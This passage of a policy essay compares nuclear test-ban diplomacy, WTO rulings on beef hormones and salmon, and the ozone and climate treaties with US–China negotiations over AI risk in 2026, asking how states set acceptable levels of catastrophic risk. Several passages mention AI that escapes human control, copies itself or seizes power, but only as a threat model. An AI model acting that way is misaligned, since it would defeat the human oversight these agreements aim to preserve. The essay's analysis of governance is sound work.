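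Khrushchev's reply also shows that Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba made it easier for him to back down. He listed the promise as the main gain, and argued that a deal which prevented both an invasion and a world war was plainly better than fighting. The promise did not change how dangerous he thought a war would be.

### The test ban that France and China refused

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. France and China refused to sign. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China tested its first in 1964.

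The Soviet Government argued that fallout from atmospheric tests threatened people everywhere, including future generations. It cited scientists' estimates that each new series endangered the health and lives of hundreds of thousands of people. More than 90 states had signed the treaty by late September. The Soviet statement quotes China as replying that the treaty protected a three-power monopoly on nuclear weapons and tied the hands of other peace-loving countries. China was prepared to work for 100 years, if necessary, to build its own bomb.

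The two governments were arguing about who should have nuclear weapons, not about how harmful fallout was. The three signatories had already tested their weapons in the atmosphere and could go on testing underground. The Soviet Government reassured its readers that the core of its nuclear strength did not depend on the kinds of weapons that underground tests improve. The treaty was therefore a much smaller sacrifice for the signatories than it would have been for a country still trying to build its first bomb.

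China also had less reason than before to go without nuclear weapons. According to the Soviet statement, Mao said in 1958 that China did not need to make such expensive weapons because the Soviet Union already had them. By 1963 the alliance had broken down, and China argued that it could no longer rely on Soviet protection. The Soviet government chose its quotations to embarrass China, but the two sides' accounts are consistent on this point. China's change of policy can therefore be explained without assuming that its view of fallout changed.

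France's motives are harder to judge from the Soviet statement, which says only that France's rulers had embarked on a nuclear armament plan that had nothing to do with peace. France kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980.

The treaty still achieved a good deal, even though two other countries kept testing in the atmosphere. Fallout builds up with each test, so the world became safer once the United States and the Soviet Union stopped. Later ozone and climate treaties also dealt with harm that accumulates. But a single reckless developer might be enough to cause a loss of control over AI, in which case a treaty that left out two determined states would do much less good.

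### How the AI danger differs

No two governments in these episodes stated a probability that both accepted. The closest thing to a formal limit, Compton's three in a million, came from one side of a war. Inside Science mentions reports that Hitler was uneasy about the same danger, but the two sides never compared estimates. The nuclear record can therefore show why leaders who know of the same danger choose differently, but not how much the risks they would accept differed.

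Leaders in a nuclear crisis can also gain by seeming reckless, because an opponent who believes they would rather fight than give way may give way first. Leaders who make public threats are therefore likely to exaggerate how much risk they would accept. A government in an AI race has less to gain from this kind of bluff if its rival is also racing, though it might still pretend to be unafraid of catastrophe to get better terms in a negotiation.

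Nuclear weapons and AI also become dangerous at different stages. A country can build thousands of nuclear weapons and never use them, and a rival's rush to build its own does not set them off. Barring an accident, someone has to decide to launch them. Fear of nuclear war can therefore stop leaders from using weapons without stopping them from building more, which is roughly what happened in the Cold War. In an AI race, development itself could cause the catastrophe, so a government that raced ahead might never get a separate chance to hold back.

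The risk that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere was more like the AI risk, because the test itself created the danger and a disaster would have killed everyone. But before the test, physicists could use known laws to calculate whether the reaction would spread. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for advanced AI, so two governments are less likely to settle their differences by agreeing that the danger is practically zero.

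The record is also biased towards survival, because every nuclear crisis that historians can study ended without a nuclear war between the superpowers. That outcome is compatible with both Kennedy's reported odds and Bundy's, so it does not prove that the leaders took a small risk.

### Statistical studies of leaders

Four episodes are too few to show whether leaders' backgrounds affect how much risk they accept. Political scientists have looked for patterns in larger samples, mostly of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

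In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis drew on the life histories of more than 2,000 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. In related work, Horowitz and Stam found that the leaders most likely to start disputes and wars included former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. Military service may make leaders more comfortable with using force, while those who see combat also learn how much harm it does. If so, two leaders could agree on the odds of a war and still disagree about how bad it would be.

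Age has a less consistent effect. Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Stam, in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (2005), found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes. But in personalist regimes, where one person dominates the government, the risk fell as leaders aged. If older leaders gambled only because they have fewer years to lose, the effect would be the same everywhere, so the political system, or how leaders reach the top in it, must matter as well.

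Jessica Weeks compared types of autocracy in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), using data from 1946 to 1999. Civilian autocracies whose senior officials could hold the leader to account were no more likely than democracies to start conflicts, while military juntas and personalist regimes were more likely to start them. The results fit her view that a few powerful insiders can restrain a leader. For example, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and their complaints included his gamble in Cuba.

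The way a leader expects to lose office also seems to matter. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans studied more than 80 years of conflict and found that leaders who faced removal by force, such as a coup, were more likely to start conflicts. Those who expected to leave in a regular way, such as through an election, had little to gain from fighting. Their earlier work found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were, on the whole, less likely to start a crisis. That earlier finding is a problem for the simplest version of gambling for resurrection. The gamble makes more sense for a leader who may otherwise be jailed or killed.

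These patterns are averages over rare events, which limits how well they predict what one leader will do. Suppose a state has a 1-in-200 chance of starting a dispute with a particular rival in a given year. If its leader's background doubled that chance to 1 in 100, the state would still be expected to start no dispute with that rival in 99 years out of 100.

Researchers also struggle to tell whether a leader's background causes conflict. A country with hostile neighbours may be more likely both to choose a former soldier and to get into disputes, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of the leader's background from that of the neighbours. Researchers do not observe how secure leaders feel, so they estimate the risk of removal from circumstances such as the economy and the leader's time in office. The data also leave out leaders' estimates of the danger, so researchers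 cannot tell whether a leader who starts more disputes is bolder than others or simply expects to win.

Applying the results to today's rivals is harder still. Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73. The age study's general pattern would suggest that Trump is more willing to use force, but the prediction for Xi depends on whether China counts as a personalist regime. How Weeks's findings apply to him depends on the same question. If senior party officials can still restrain or remove Xi, China resembles the civilian governments that Weeks found were no more warlike than democracies. That became harder to believe in 2018, when China abolished the two-term limit for its president.

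## Agreed science and separate limits in trade law and climate treaties

Leaders in nuclear crises rarely compared their estimates of the danger, but governments that block food imports on health grounds must explain how they assessed the risk. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require them to show scientific evidence of a risk but let them decide how much of that risk to accept. Climate treaties also start from shared findings, but all countries share one atmosphere, so they cannot each have the level of risk they prefer.

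### The right to choose a limit

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as contaminated food and imported disease. Each rule must rest on a risk assessment. Each member then decides how much protection of life or health it considers appropriate within its territory. The agreement calls this the "appropriate level of protection", and many members call it the "acceptable level of risk", according to a note in the agreement.

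WTO members do not have to carry out their own risk assessments and may rely on one by another country or an international organisation. One government can therefore ban a product that another allows, even when both rely on the same assessment.

The agreement restricts how a member pursues its chosen limit. A rule must not restrict trade more than is needed to meet the limit, and a member must accept a foreign safety method if the exporter shows that it meets the limit. Members must also avoid arbitrary differences in the risks they accept in comparable situations if the differences discriminate against other countries or disguise a restriction on trade. If the evidence is insufficient, a member may adopt a provisional rule, but it must look for more evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time.

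### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s the European Communities, now part of the European Union (EU), banned beef from cattle fattened with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, where farmers used these hormones, challenged the ban. The case reached the Appellate Body, the appeal tribunal of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled on it in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998).

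Most of the studies the Europeans submitted found five of the six hormones safe if farmers used them properly, and there was almost no evidence on the sixth. One expert, Dr Lucier, estimated that one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating the treated meat. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean up to 371 cases among the EU's 371 million people, but the estimate referred only to women, so about half that number would be more accurate.

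People who accept Lucier's estimate could still disagree about whether to accept the meat. Suppose they consider a case of cancer as bad as losing $5 million. A one-in-a-million risk then costs each person $5, which is worth accepting for someone who saves $20 over a lifetime from cheaper beef but not for someone who saves $2. Europe already had a beef surplus, so it probably had less to gain from faster-growing cattle than the United States did.

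The Appellate Body called a member's right to set its own level of protection "autonomous" and said a risk did not have to reach a minimum size before a government could act on it. Governments could sometimes follow a minority of qualified scientists. The Appellate Body also let them consider the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones, because an assessment should cover risk "in human societies as they actually exist".

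The Europeans still lost because their evidence did not reasonably support a ban. They had not properly assessed the danger of misuse, and Lucier's estimate did not come from a study of hormone residues in meat. If a sound study had found the same one-in-a-million risk, they could probably have kept the ban under this part of the agreement.

The United States and Canada argued that Europe's rules were inconsistent because it banned growth hormones in cattle but let farmers give piglets carbadox, a feed additive known to cause cancer, without limiting the residues in pork. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed that this difference was unjustifiable. But it found that the hormone ban responded to real public anxiety and was not a disguised way to keep out American beef, since European farmers could not use the hormones either.

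The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef despite trade retaliation. In July 1999 the United States and Canada suspended trade concessions worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million respectively, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. The later settlements did not require either side to adopt the other's view of the risk. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2014) describes a 2009 deal in which the EU opened its market to American beef raised without the hormones and the United States suspended its higher duties. In 2019 the EU agreed to reserve 35,000 tonnes of its import quota for the United States without changing its safety standards, EU Reporter reported. Canada settled through a wider trade agreement that let it export 50,000 tons of hormone-free beef duty-free, according to Euromeat News' *EU and Canada ended hormone-treated meat dispute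 after 21 years*.

### Salmon, bait and a limit of zero

In 1975 Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon to keep out fish diseases. A draft government report in 1995 recommended allowing imports of ocean-caught Pacific salmon under certain conditions, but the final report in 1996 recommended keeping the ban. Canada challenged the ban at the WTO, and the Appellate Body ruled against Australia in *Australia – Salmon* (1998).

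The ruling separates the estimate of a risk from the decision about how much to accept. A country may set its limit at zero risk, but it must still assess how likely a disease is to arrive and spread, in words or in numbers. Australia often said only that harm was possible in its report. The Appellate Body added that gaps in knowledge did not excuse a country from making this assessment.

Australia also failed the consistency test. It allowed imports of live ornamental fish and herring for bait, which the evidence suggested were at least as dangerous as salmon. Suppose salmon imports would bring a 1% yearly chance of an outbreak and bait herring already brought a 3% chance. A government that refused the salmon but accepted the herring would need to explain why.

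One possible explanation is that the herring brings larger benefits. A consistent government could then accept a 3% risk from the herring and refuse a 1% risk from the other product. The WTO rule forbids such differences only if they are unjustifiable and distort trade. In the hormone case, the Appellate Body let Europe treat hormones for sick animals more leniently than hormones for fattening herds, because vets treated fewer animals and did so under stricter controls.

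The salmon case also produced a legal answer to the identification problem, the difficulty of working out a government's beliefs and values from its choices. Australia's ban implied that it would accept no risk, but Australia said it aimed for "very low" risk, not zero. The Appellate Body held that judges cannot simply infer a country's level of protection from its ban, because the level is an objective and the ban is a means of achieving it. WTO members therefore have an implicit duty to state their limit clearly enough for others to test their rules against it. If a member does not, a WTO panel may infer the limit from the member's rule.

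Governments are not always sincere about the limits they state, however. The first panel suspected that pressure from Australia's salmon industry caused the change between the 1995 and 1996 reports, and the Appellate Body let the panel count the unexplained change as one sign of disguised protection. Governments could similarly call a rival's AI systems too dangerous in order to protect their own companies.

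Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new import rules. Canada challenged these too, but according to a law journal article by Taylor, a WTO panel upheld all but one provision.

### Why separate limits work for food

The SPS Agreement lets governments disagree peacefully because each can apply its own limit. The EU can ban hormone-treated beef while Americans go on eating it, with no extra risk to Europeans. The main cost to the exporting country is lost sales, which it can recover through tariffs or a better deal on other products.

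If the hormones drifted across the Atlantic in the air, separate limits would no longer work. Europeans would breathe them whatever they ate, and their exposure would depend on American rules. The agreement gives each government the right to choose a level of protection for life and health only within its own territory, but a government could not then use that right without changing what happened abroad.

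### Approving climate science line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate change in long reports written by scientists, who also draft a short summary for policymakers. Governments comment on the draft, then send delegates to a meeting with the scientists, where the delegates approve the summary line by line and by consensus. The scientists check that each change still agrees with the full report.

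This gives governments an agreed text, but they sometimes edit it to protect their interests. In 2014 they removed charts of emissions by country income group from a summary, partly because the charts might affect negotiations over who should cut emissions. The material stayed in the full report.

The IPCC does not choose how much warming the world should accept. The 1992 climate convention commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define the word. In 2014 the IPCC wrote that deciding what counts as dangerous involves value judgements as well as risk assessment.

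### 1.5°C and 2°C

Governments had made different judgements well before then. In 2009 the Alliance of Small Island States called for warming to stay well below 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. That year the leaders of the largest economies, including the United States, China and India, recognised "the scientific view" that it should not exceed 2°C. Both groups had the IPCC's 2007 report, which recommended neither figure. By calling 2°C a scientific view, the large economies presented their choice of acceptable risk as a scientific finding.

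Differences in what countries stand to lose explain much of the disagreement. Countries such as Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands lie only a few metres above the sea, so rising water threatens their existence. Small island states also produce less than 1% of the world's emissions, so a stricter limit would require few cuts from them. Large emitters would have to change their energy systems much faster, and oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia would lose sales.

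But the islands may be no more cautious than other countries. Suppose every government would accept up to a 5% chance of losing a tenth of its land. If 2°C of warming brought a 50% chance of this to an atoll and a 1% chance to a large continental country, the atoll would reject 2°C and the continental country would accept it. They would agree on the science and accept the same level of risk, but face different dangers. The temperature dispute is therefore weaker evidence of different attitudes to risk than it first appears. This difference in exposure would disappear in an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

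The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits countries to hold warming to "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. This wording let island states and large emitters sign the same treaty, but it left open how far below 2°C is "well below" and what chance of exceeding these limits is acceptable.

How much carbon dioxide the world can emit depends heavily on the chance it wants of staying within a given warming limit. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that amount, counted from the start of 2020, for different chances of staying within each limit.

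| Chance of staying within the limit | 1.5°C: billion tonnes of CO₂ | 2°C: billion tonnes of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 900 | 2,300 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,350 |
| 67% | 400 | 1,150 |
| 83% | 300 | 900 |

The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so raising the chance of staying within 1.5°C from 50% to 83% means giving up about five years of emissions. A government that wants an 83% chance of staying below 2°C and one that accepts a 17% chance of staying below 1.5°C would both set an emissions limit of 900 billion tonnes. A treaty's temperature target therefore doesn't show how much risk a government accepts unless the government also says how sure it wants to be of meeting the target.

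The Paris meeting asked the IPCC to study warming of 1.5°C in more detail. Governments approved the summary of the resulting report in October 2018. The report found that 70 to 90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. At talks in Poland that December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. The American delegation had already said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Approving a text line by line is therefore weaker than agreeing on a probability, because a government can approve a sentence it does not believe.

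Under the Paris Agreement, each country decides its own emission cuts. This resembles the freedom countries have under the SPS Agreement, but the warming each country experiences depends on every country's cuts. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, well above both of the treaty's temperature goals.

### Why governments acted on ozone

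Governments responded much more strongly to damage to the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases responsible, and later agreed to phase them out. Greater scientific certainty does not fully explain this response, because they signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica.

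A difference in national attitudes to risk does not explain it either. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) recounts that the United States supported ozone controls early but generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant on ozone and supported climate limits. If one country were simply more cautious about the environment, it would have been the stronger supporter of limits in both cases.

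The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed the reversal to each treaty's expected costs and benefits for the United States. His *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compared the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emission targets for rich countries. His approximate US figures are below.

| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
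| Acting alone on ozone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

These estimates are uncertain, but the gaps between costs and benefits are so wide that large errors would not change the result. The Montreal Protocol would have been worthwhile for the United States even if its benefits were 100 times smaller, while Kyoto would not have been worthwhile even if its benefits were 20 times larger. The ozone danger was far above the break-even level at which the United States would act, so governments did not need an exact probability or shared values to reach the same decision.

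The figures for acting alone matter most for the comparison with AI. The United States could protect its own people from ozone loss even if no other country followed, so it could start without having to trust the others. Sunstein thought that even ending all American and Chinese emissions would not greatly reduce climate change, because greenhouse gases accumulate. That was probably too pessimistic, since the two countries now produce more than 40% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, but neither can solve the problem alone.

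Costs also differ between countries within a single climate agreement. In *Global Warming and Social Justice*, Posner and Sunstein (2008) expected a worldwide carbon tax of $70 a ton to be especially expensive for the United States. Orszag and Dinan agree that a worldwide system of incentives would make emission cuts cheaper overall, but think it would do much less to change how the benefits are distributed. A cheaper treaty could therefore win over governments put off by the expense without offering much more to those that expect little damage from climate change.

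The lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) objected that Sunstein played down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change. He pointed out that a much wider range of activities causes climate change and that dealing with it requires much more extensive measures. This is a good reason to doubt that the success on ozone could be copied, but it supports Sunstein's main argument, because replacing a few chemicals costs less than replacing most of the world's energy supply. Magraw also doubted that cost-benefit analysis was reliable and suggested that governments might have other motives.

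Canada's record supports that second objection. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compares the United States and Australia, which had not ratified Kyoto, with Japan, Russia, Canada and the EU, which had. It considers electoral incentives, policymakers' moral commitments, political institutions and international influences. Canada and the United States had similar targets, cuts of 6% and 7% from 1990 levels, and emissions in both countries had risen well above 1990 levels. Canada ratified the treaty in 2002 anyway, but it did not cut its emissions enough to meet the target and announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Values and politics helped determine which countries ratified, but costs seem to have mattered more once governments had to act.

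The ozone treaty also gave poorer countries extra time to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less attractive. These terms gave governments with different stakes more reason to accept the same controls, even if they disagreed about how bad ozone loss would be.

### What carries over to AI

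The trade rules could work for AI systems that mainly endanger the people who use them. If a foreign chatbot gave bad medical advice, one country could ban it and another could allow it, and each would bear the consequences of its own decision. The requirements to state a limit, support it with an assessment and apply it consistently could also help with more serious AI risks, but governments have seldom stated a limit for AI catastrophe.

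Letting each state choose its own limit, as trade law does, would not work for a loss of control of AI. If States A and B agreed that a new system had a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, A, with its higher break-even risk, would build it and B would ban it. A rule modelled on the SPS Agreement would allow both decisions, but B's people would face almost the same danger as A's. A ban at B's border could not protect them, and no later payment could compensate those who were killed.

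An AI panel modelled on the IPCC might get both governments to approve the 10% figure, but they would still have to decide whether 10% was too high. A compromise as loose as the Paris Agreement could be more dangerous for AI than for the climate. Warming does more damage with each fraction of a degree, so a country that misses its target can still reduce the harm by cutting some emissions. But if AI becomes uncontrollable at some unknown threshold, limits too weak to keep it below that threshold may achieve little. The experiments on uncertain thresholds suggest that each government would be tempted to leave the caution to others.

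Far fewer states lead AI development than drive climate change. If the United States and China both stopped developing AI, they would remove a much larger share of its immediate danger than they could remove from climate change by ending their emissions. But the ozone treaty succeeded partly because companies could replace CFCs cheaply, whereas a government that gives up advanced AI may expect to lose wealth and power. The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a safer kind of AI that provided most of the same benefits. Governments would then give up less by forgoing the dangerous kind, even if the agreed probability of catastrophe stayed the same.

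## What governments have said about AI risk and how much of it they accept

By early December 2026, the United States and China had publicly agreed on some of the dangers of AI. They had also agreed to talk about the risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not publicly agreed on how likely any of the dangers was, although the theories and models assume that states agree on the probability of AI catastrophe.

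### A shared list of dangers

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025), the signatories acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. The signatories did not say how likely such harm was. China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges.

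The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the Chinese and US governments a common scientific reference. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, recommends using the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and wider harm to society) as a framework for talks between them. But the report does not give an agreed probability. Its first full edition, in January 2025, found that some experts considered loss of control within several years implausible while others considered it likely, so a government could accept that summary and still put the risk at 1% or at 30%.

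Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, technical standards and company papers, and rated how closely the two countries' views of each risk matched. The match was strong on unreliable systems but only moderate on dangerous capabilities. Documents from both countries mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the American ones discussed AI that escapes human control much more. The two sides also understood some dangers differently. A Chinese think tank that tests models treated hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, like gambling and pornography, while President Biden's executive order on AI addressed how much AI would add to someone's ability to build a weapon.

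These ratings measure whether the two countries understand a risk in the same way, not how likely they think it is. They are also out of date. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since revoked Biden's order, which supplied many of the American passages. A Chinese government framework from September 2024 includes a warning that AI might copy itself and try to seize control from humans, so the two countries may now differ less on loss of control.

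*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes a bolder claim of agreement. It names four dangers that "nobody disputes": cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. Yet it calls the last of these the most debated. Its evidence is that governments are adopting similar precautions, such as testing models before release and giving special attention to those trained with roughly 10²⁶ or more calculations.

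Similar precautions are good evidence that governments worry about similar dangers, but they are not evidence that governments assign similar probabilities to those dangers, because people also take precautions against dangers they consider remote. Airports, for example, screen every passenger for weapons, though very few carry one.

### No official probability

Neither the United States nor China appears to have published a probability of AI catastrophe or the highest probability it would accept, and no other government is known to have done so. To agree on a probability, the two countries would have to specify the event, the period and the course of action it covers, and no public statement by either country does this. Secret estimates may exist, but they would not amount to an agreement between the two countries.

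Individuals have been more willing than governments to give numbers. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), a senior safety researcher at the American AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade at 10%. This estimate is for a defined event and period, but has no stated assumption about whether developers race or slow down. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested about 15% in a 2023 podcast interview, but she was speaking for herself, not the government.

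### Who sets the limit

Some rules do require a limit on risk. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) promise to define risk levels for their most capable models and decide which are acceptable. They must cover the same four dangers as the GCSP article. If a company judges a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk or withhold the model. The European Commission's AI Office can examine the company's reasoning, but the code sets no common limit.

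China's AI Safety Governance Framework gives a larger role to an official body, the national standards committee TC260, which published it in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The revised version grades risks by how capable a system is and by where and how widely people use it. GCSP reports that TC260 has a separate tier for advanced systems trained with about 10²⁶ calculations. Such a tier identifies systems that need more scrutiny but doesn't set a limit on the acceptable risk of catastrophe.

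In June 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which companies would give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before releasing them. The order rejected compulsory licences.

| | Who sets the limit | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Each company, with review by the AI Office | Mainly what a model can do |
| China's governance framework | A standards committee sets the grades, but no maximum probability | Use, capability and scale |
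| US order of June 2026 | Nobody | No limit, only voluntary testing |

If each company sets its own risk limit, a government may not know how much risk the country accepts in total. If ten companies each release a system with an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6%. A government with State B's break-even risk of 6% would refuse that total, even if it had found each company's limit reasonable.

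### The Beijing summit

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in May 2024, and later that year their governments agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. They did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the main talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), covers trade, Taiwan and the war in Ukraine but does not mention AI. Five days after the talks, a ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

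US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned US-China talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists. Both governments could support that aim without slowing their own AI development, so their support would be little evidence of how much risk of losing control either would accept.

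Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Meanwhile, Xi used a July speech in Shanghai to call for laws, early warning systems and emergency plans to keep AI "always under human control". China also launched an international AI organisation with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

### The Washington summit

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, and Bessent said the United States had proposed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts these talks with Trump's speech to the United Nations two days later, in which he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

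On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi then said publicly that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries.

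The presidents sound closer in China's account of their private talks, which Stan (2026) quotes in *‘Always under human control’*. According to that account, Xi said that the two countries may compete but can cooperate even more, and Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity". The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so the remark attributed to Trump comes from China's version.

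The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. It said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. But *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, still calls it AI, and lists the dialogue and the channel seventh.

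The difference in names may be trivial, but the governments also left unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If they agree on these details, the channel could help even if they accept very different levels of AI risk. Xiao points out that a government might mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and neither government gains from an accidental war.

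### The Shenzhen talks

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

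The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how the agreement would work. A human could be "involved" by approving each strike or merely by being able to switch the system off. Sun Chenghao, another researcher at Tsinghua, had argued in May that the earlier understanding on nuclear weapons needed more detailed rules and that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic.

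| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | AI should remain under human control |

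None of these announcements required either country to slow down, so both governments could agree to them regardless of how much risk of catastrophe they would accept. Similarly, the first nuclear powers could give up atmospheric tests while still testing underground.

Xi sounded more cautious than Trump throughout the year, but that is weak evidence that China would accept less risk. Even a government developing AI as fast as it could would want to keep control of it, and in his public remarks at the summits Xi did not offer to slow Chinese development. The cautious language also has diplomatic uses. Roytburg notes that it echoed what other speakers had just told the UN Security Council, which let China present itself as the responsible power.

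### Reasons for not going further

Officials and analysts in both countries gave several reasons for the lack of stronger limits. Only some of these reasons imply that the governments accept different levels of risk.

| Reason | Is it a difference in acceptable risk? |
|---|---|
| Doubt about the danger | No, it is a different estimate of the probability |
| Fear of falling behind | Yes, if one government fears it more than the other |
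| Economic growth | Yes, if one government values the gains more |
| Domestic politics | Yes, if it changes what leaders stand to gain or lose |
| Distrust | No, it is a belief about what the rival will do |

Trump expressed doubt about the danger most bluntly, calling fears of AI a hoax in September. If he believes this, he may resist limits because he thinks catastrophe is unlikely, rather than because he is willing to accept a high risk. But a leader who wants to race also has a reason to call the danger small, so the identification problem arises again: his statement may not reflect his actual estimate. The DOJ remark could likewise mean that he thinks existing laws make AI safe enough, or only that he dislikes new ones.

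Analysts consulted by ABC News also disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, though they saw it as a threat to both countries. CICIR, a think tank linked to the Chinese state, warned in May that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It did not say how likely that was, so readers cannot tell whether its analysts would accept more or less risk than their American counterparts.

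### Fear of falling behind

American officials were much clearer about their fear of losing to China. Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump told reporters that month that "Whoever wins with AI wins", and said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

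If Bessent meant this literally, he considers defeat about as bad as catastrophe. In Roussel's model, a state with those values and an equally matched rival joins a pause only once both agree that the risk of catastrophe is at least about 50%. Bessent may not have meant it literally, since politicians exaggerate and he also led the talks with China. But his statements and Trump's are the clearest public evidence that concern for relative position raises the risk the US government would accept.

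Chinese officials complained more about American attempts to hold China back. They criticised US controls on chip exports, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" after Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that China would not accept safety rules "defined unilaterally by the US". If the Chinese government thinks American rules would keep it in second place, it has its own reason to resist them. The two governments might then be equally afraid of falling behind, which would raise the risk both would accept without creating a difference between them.

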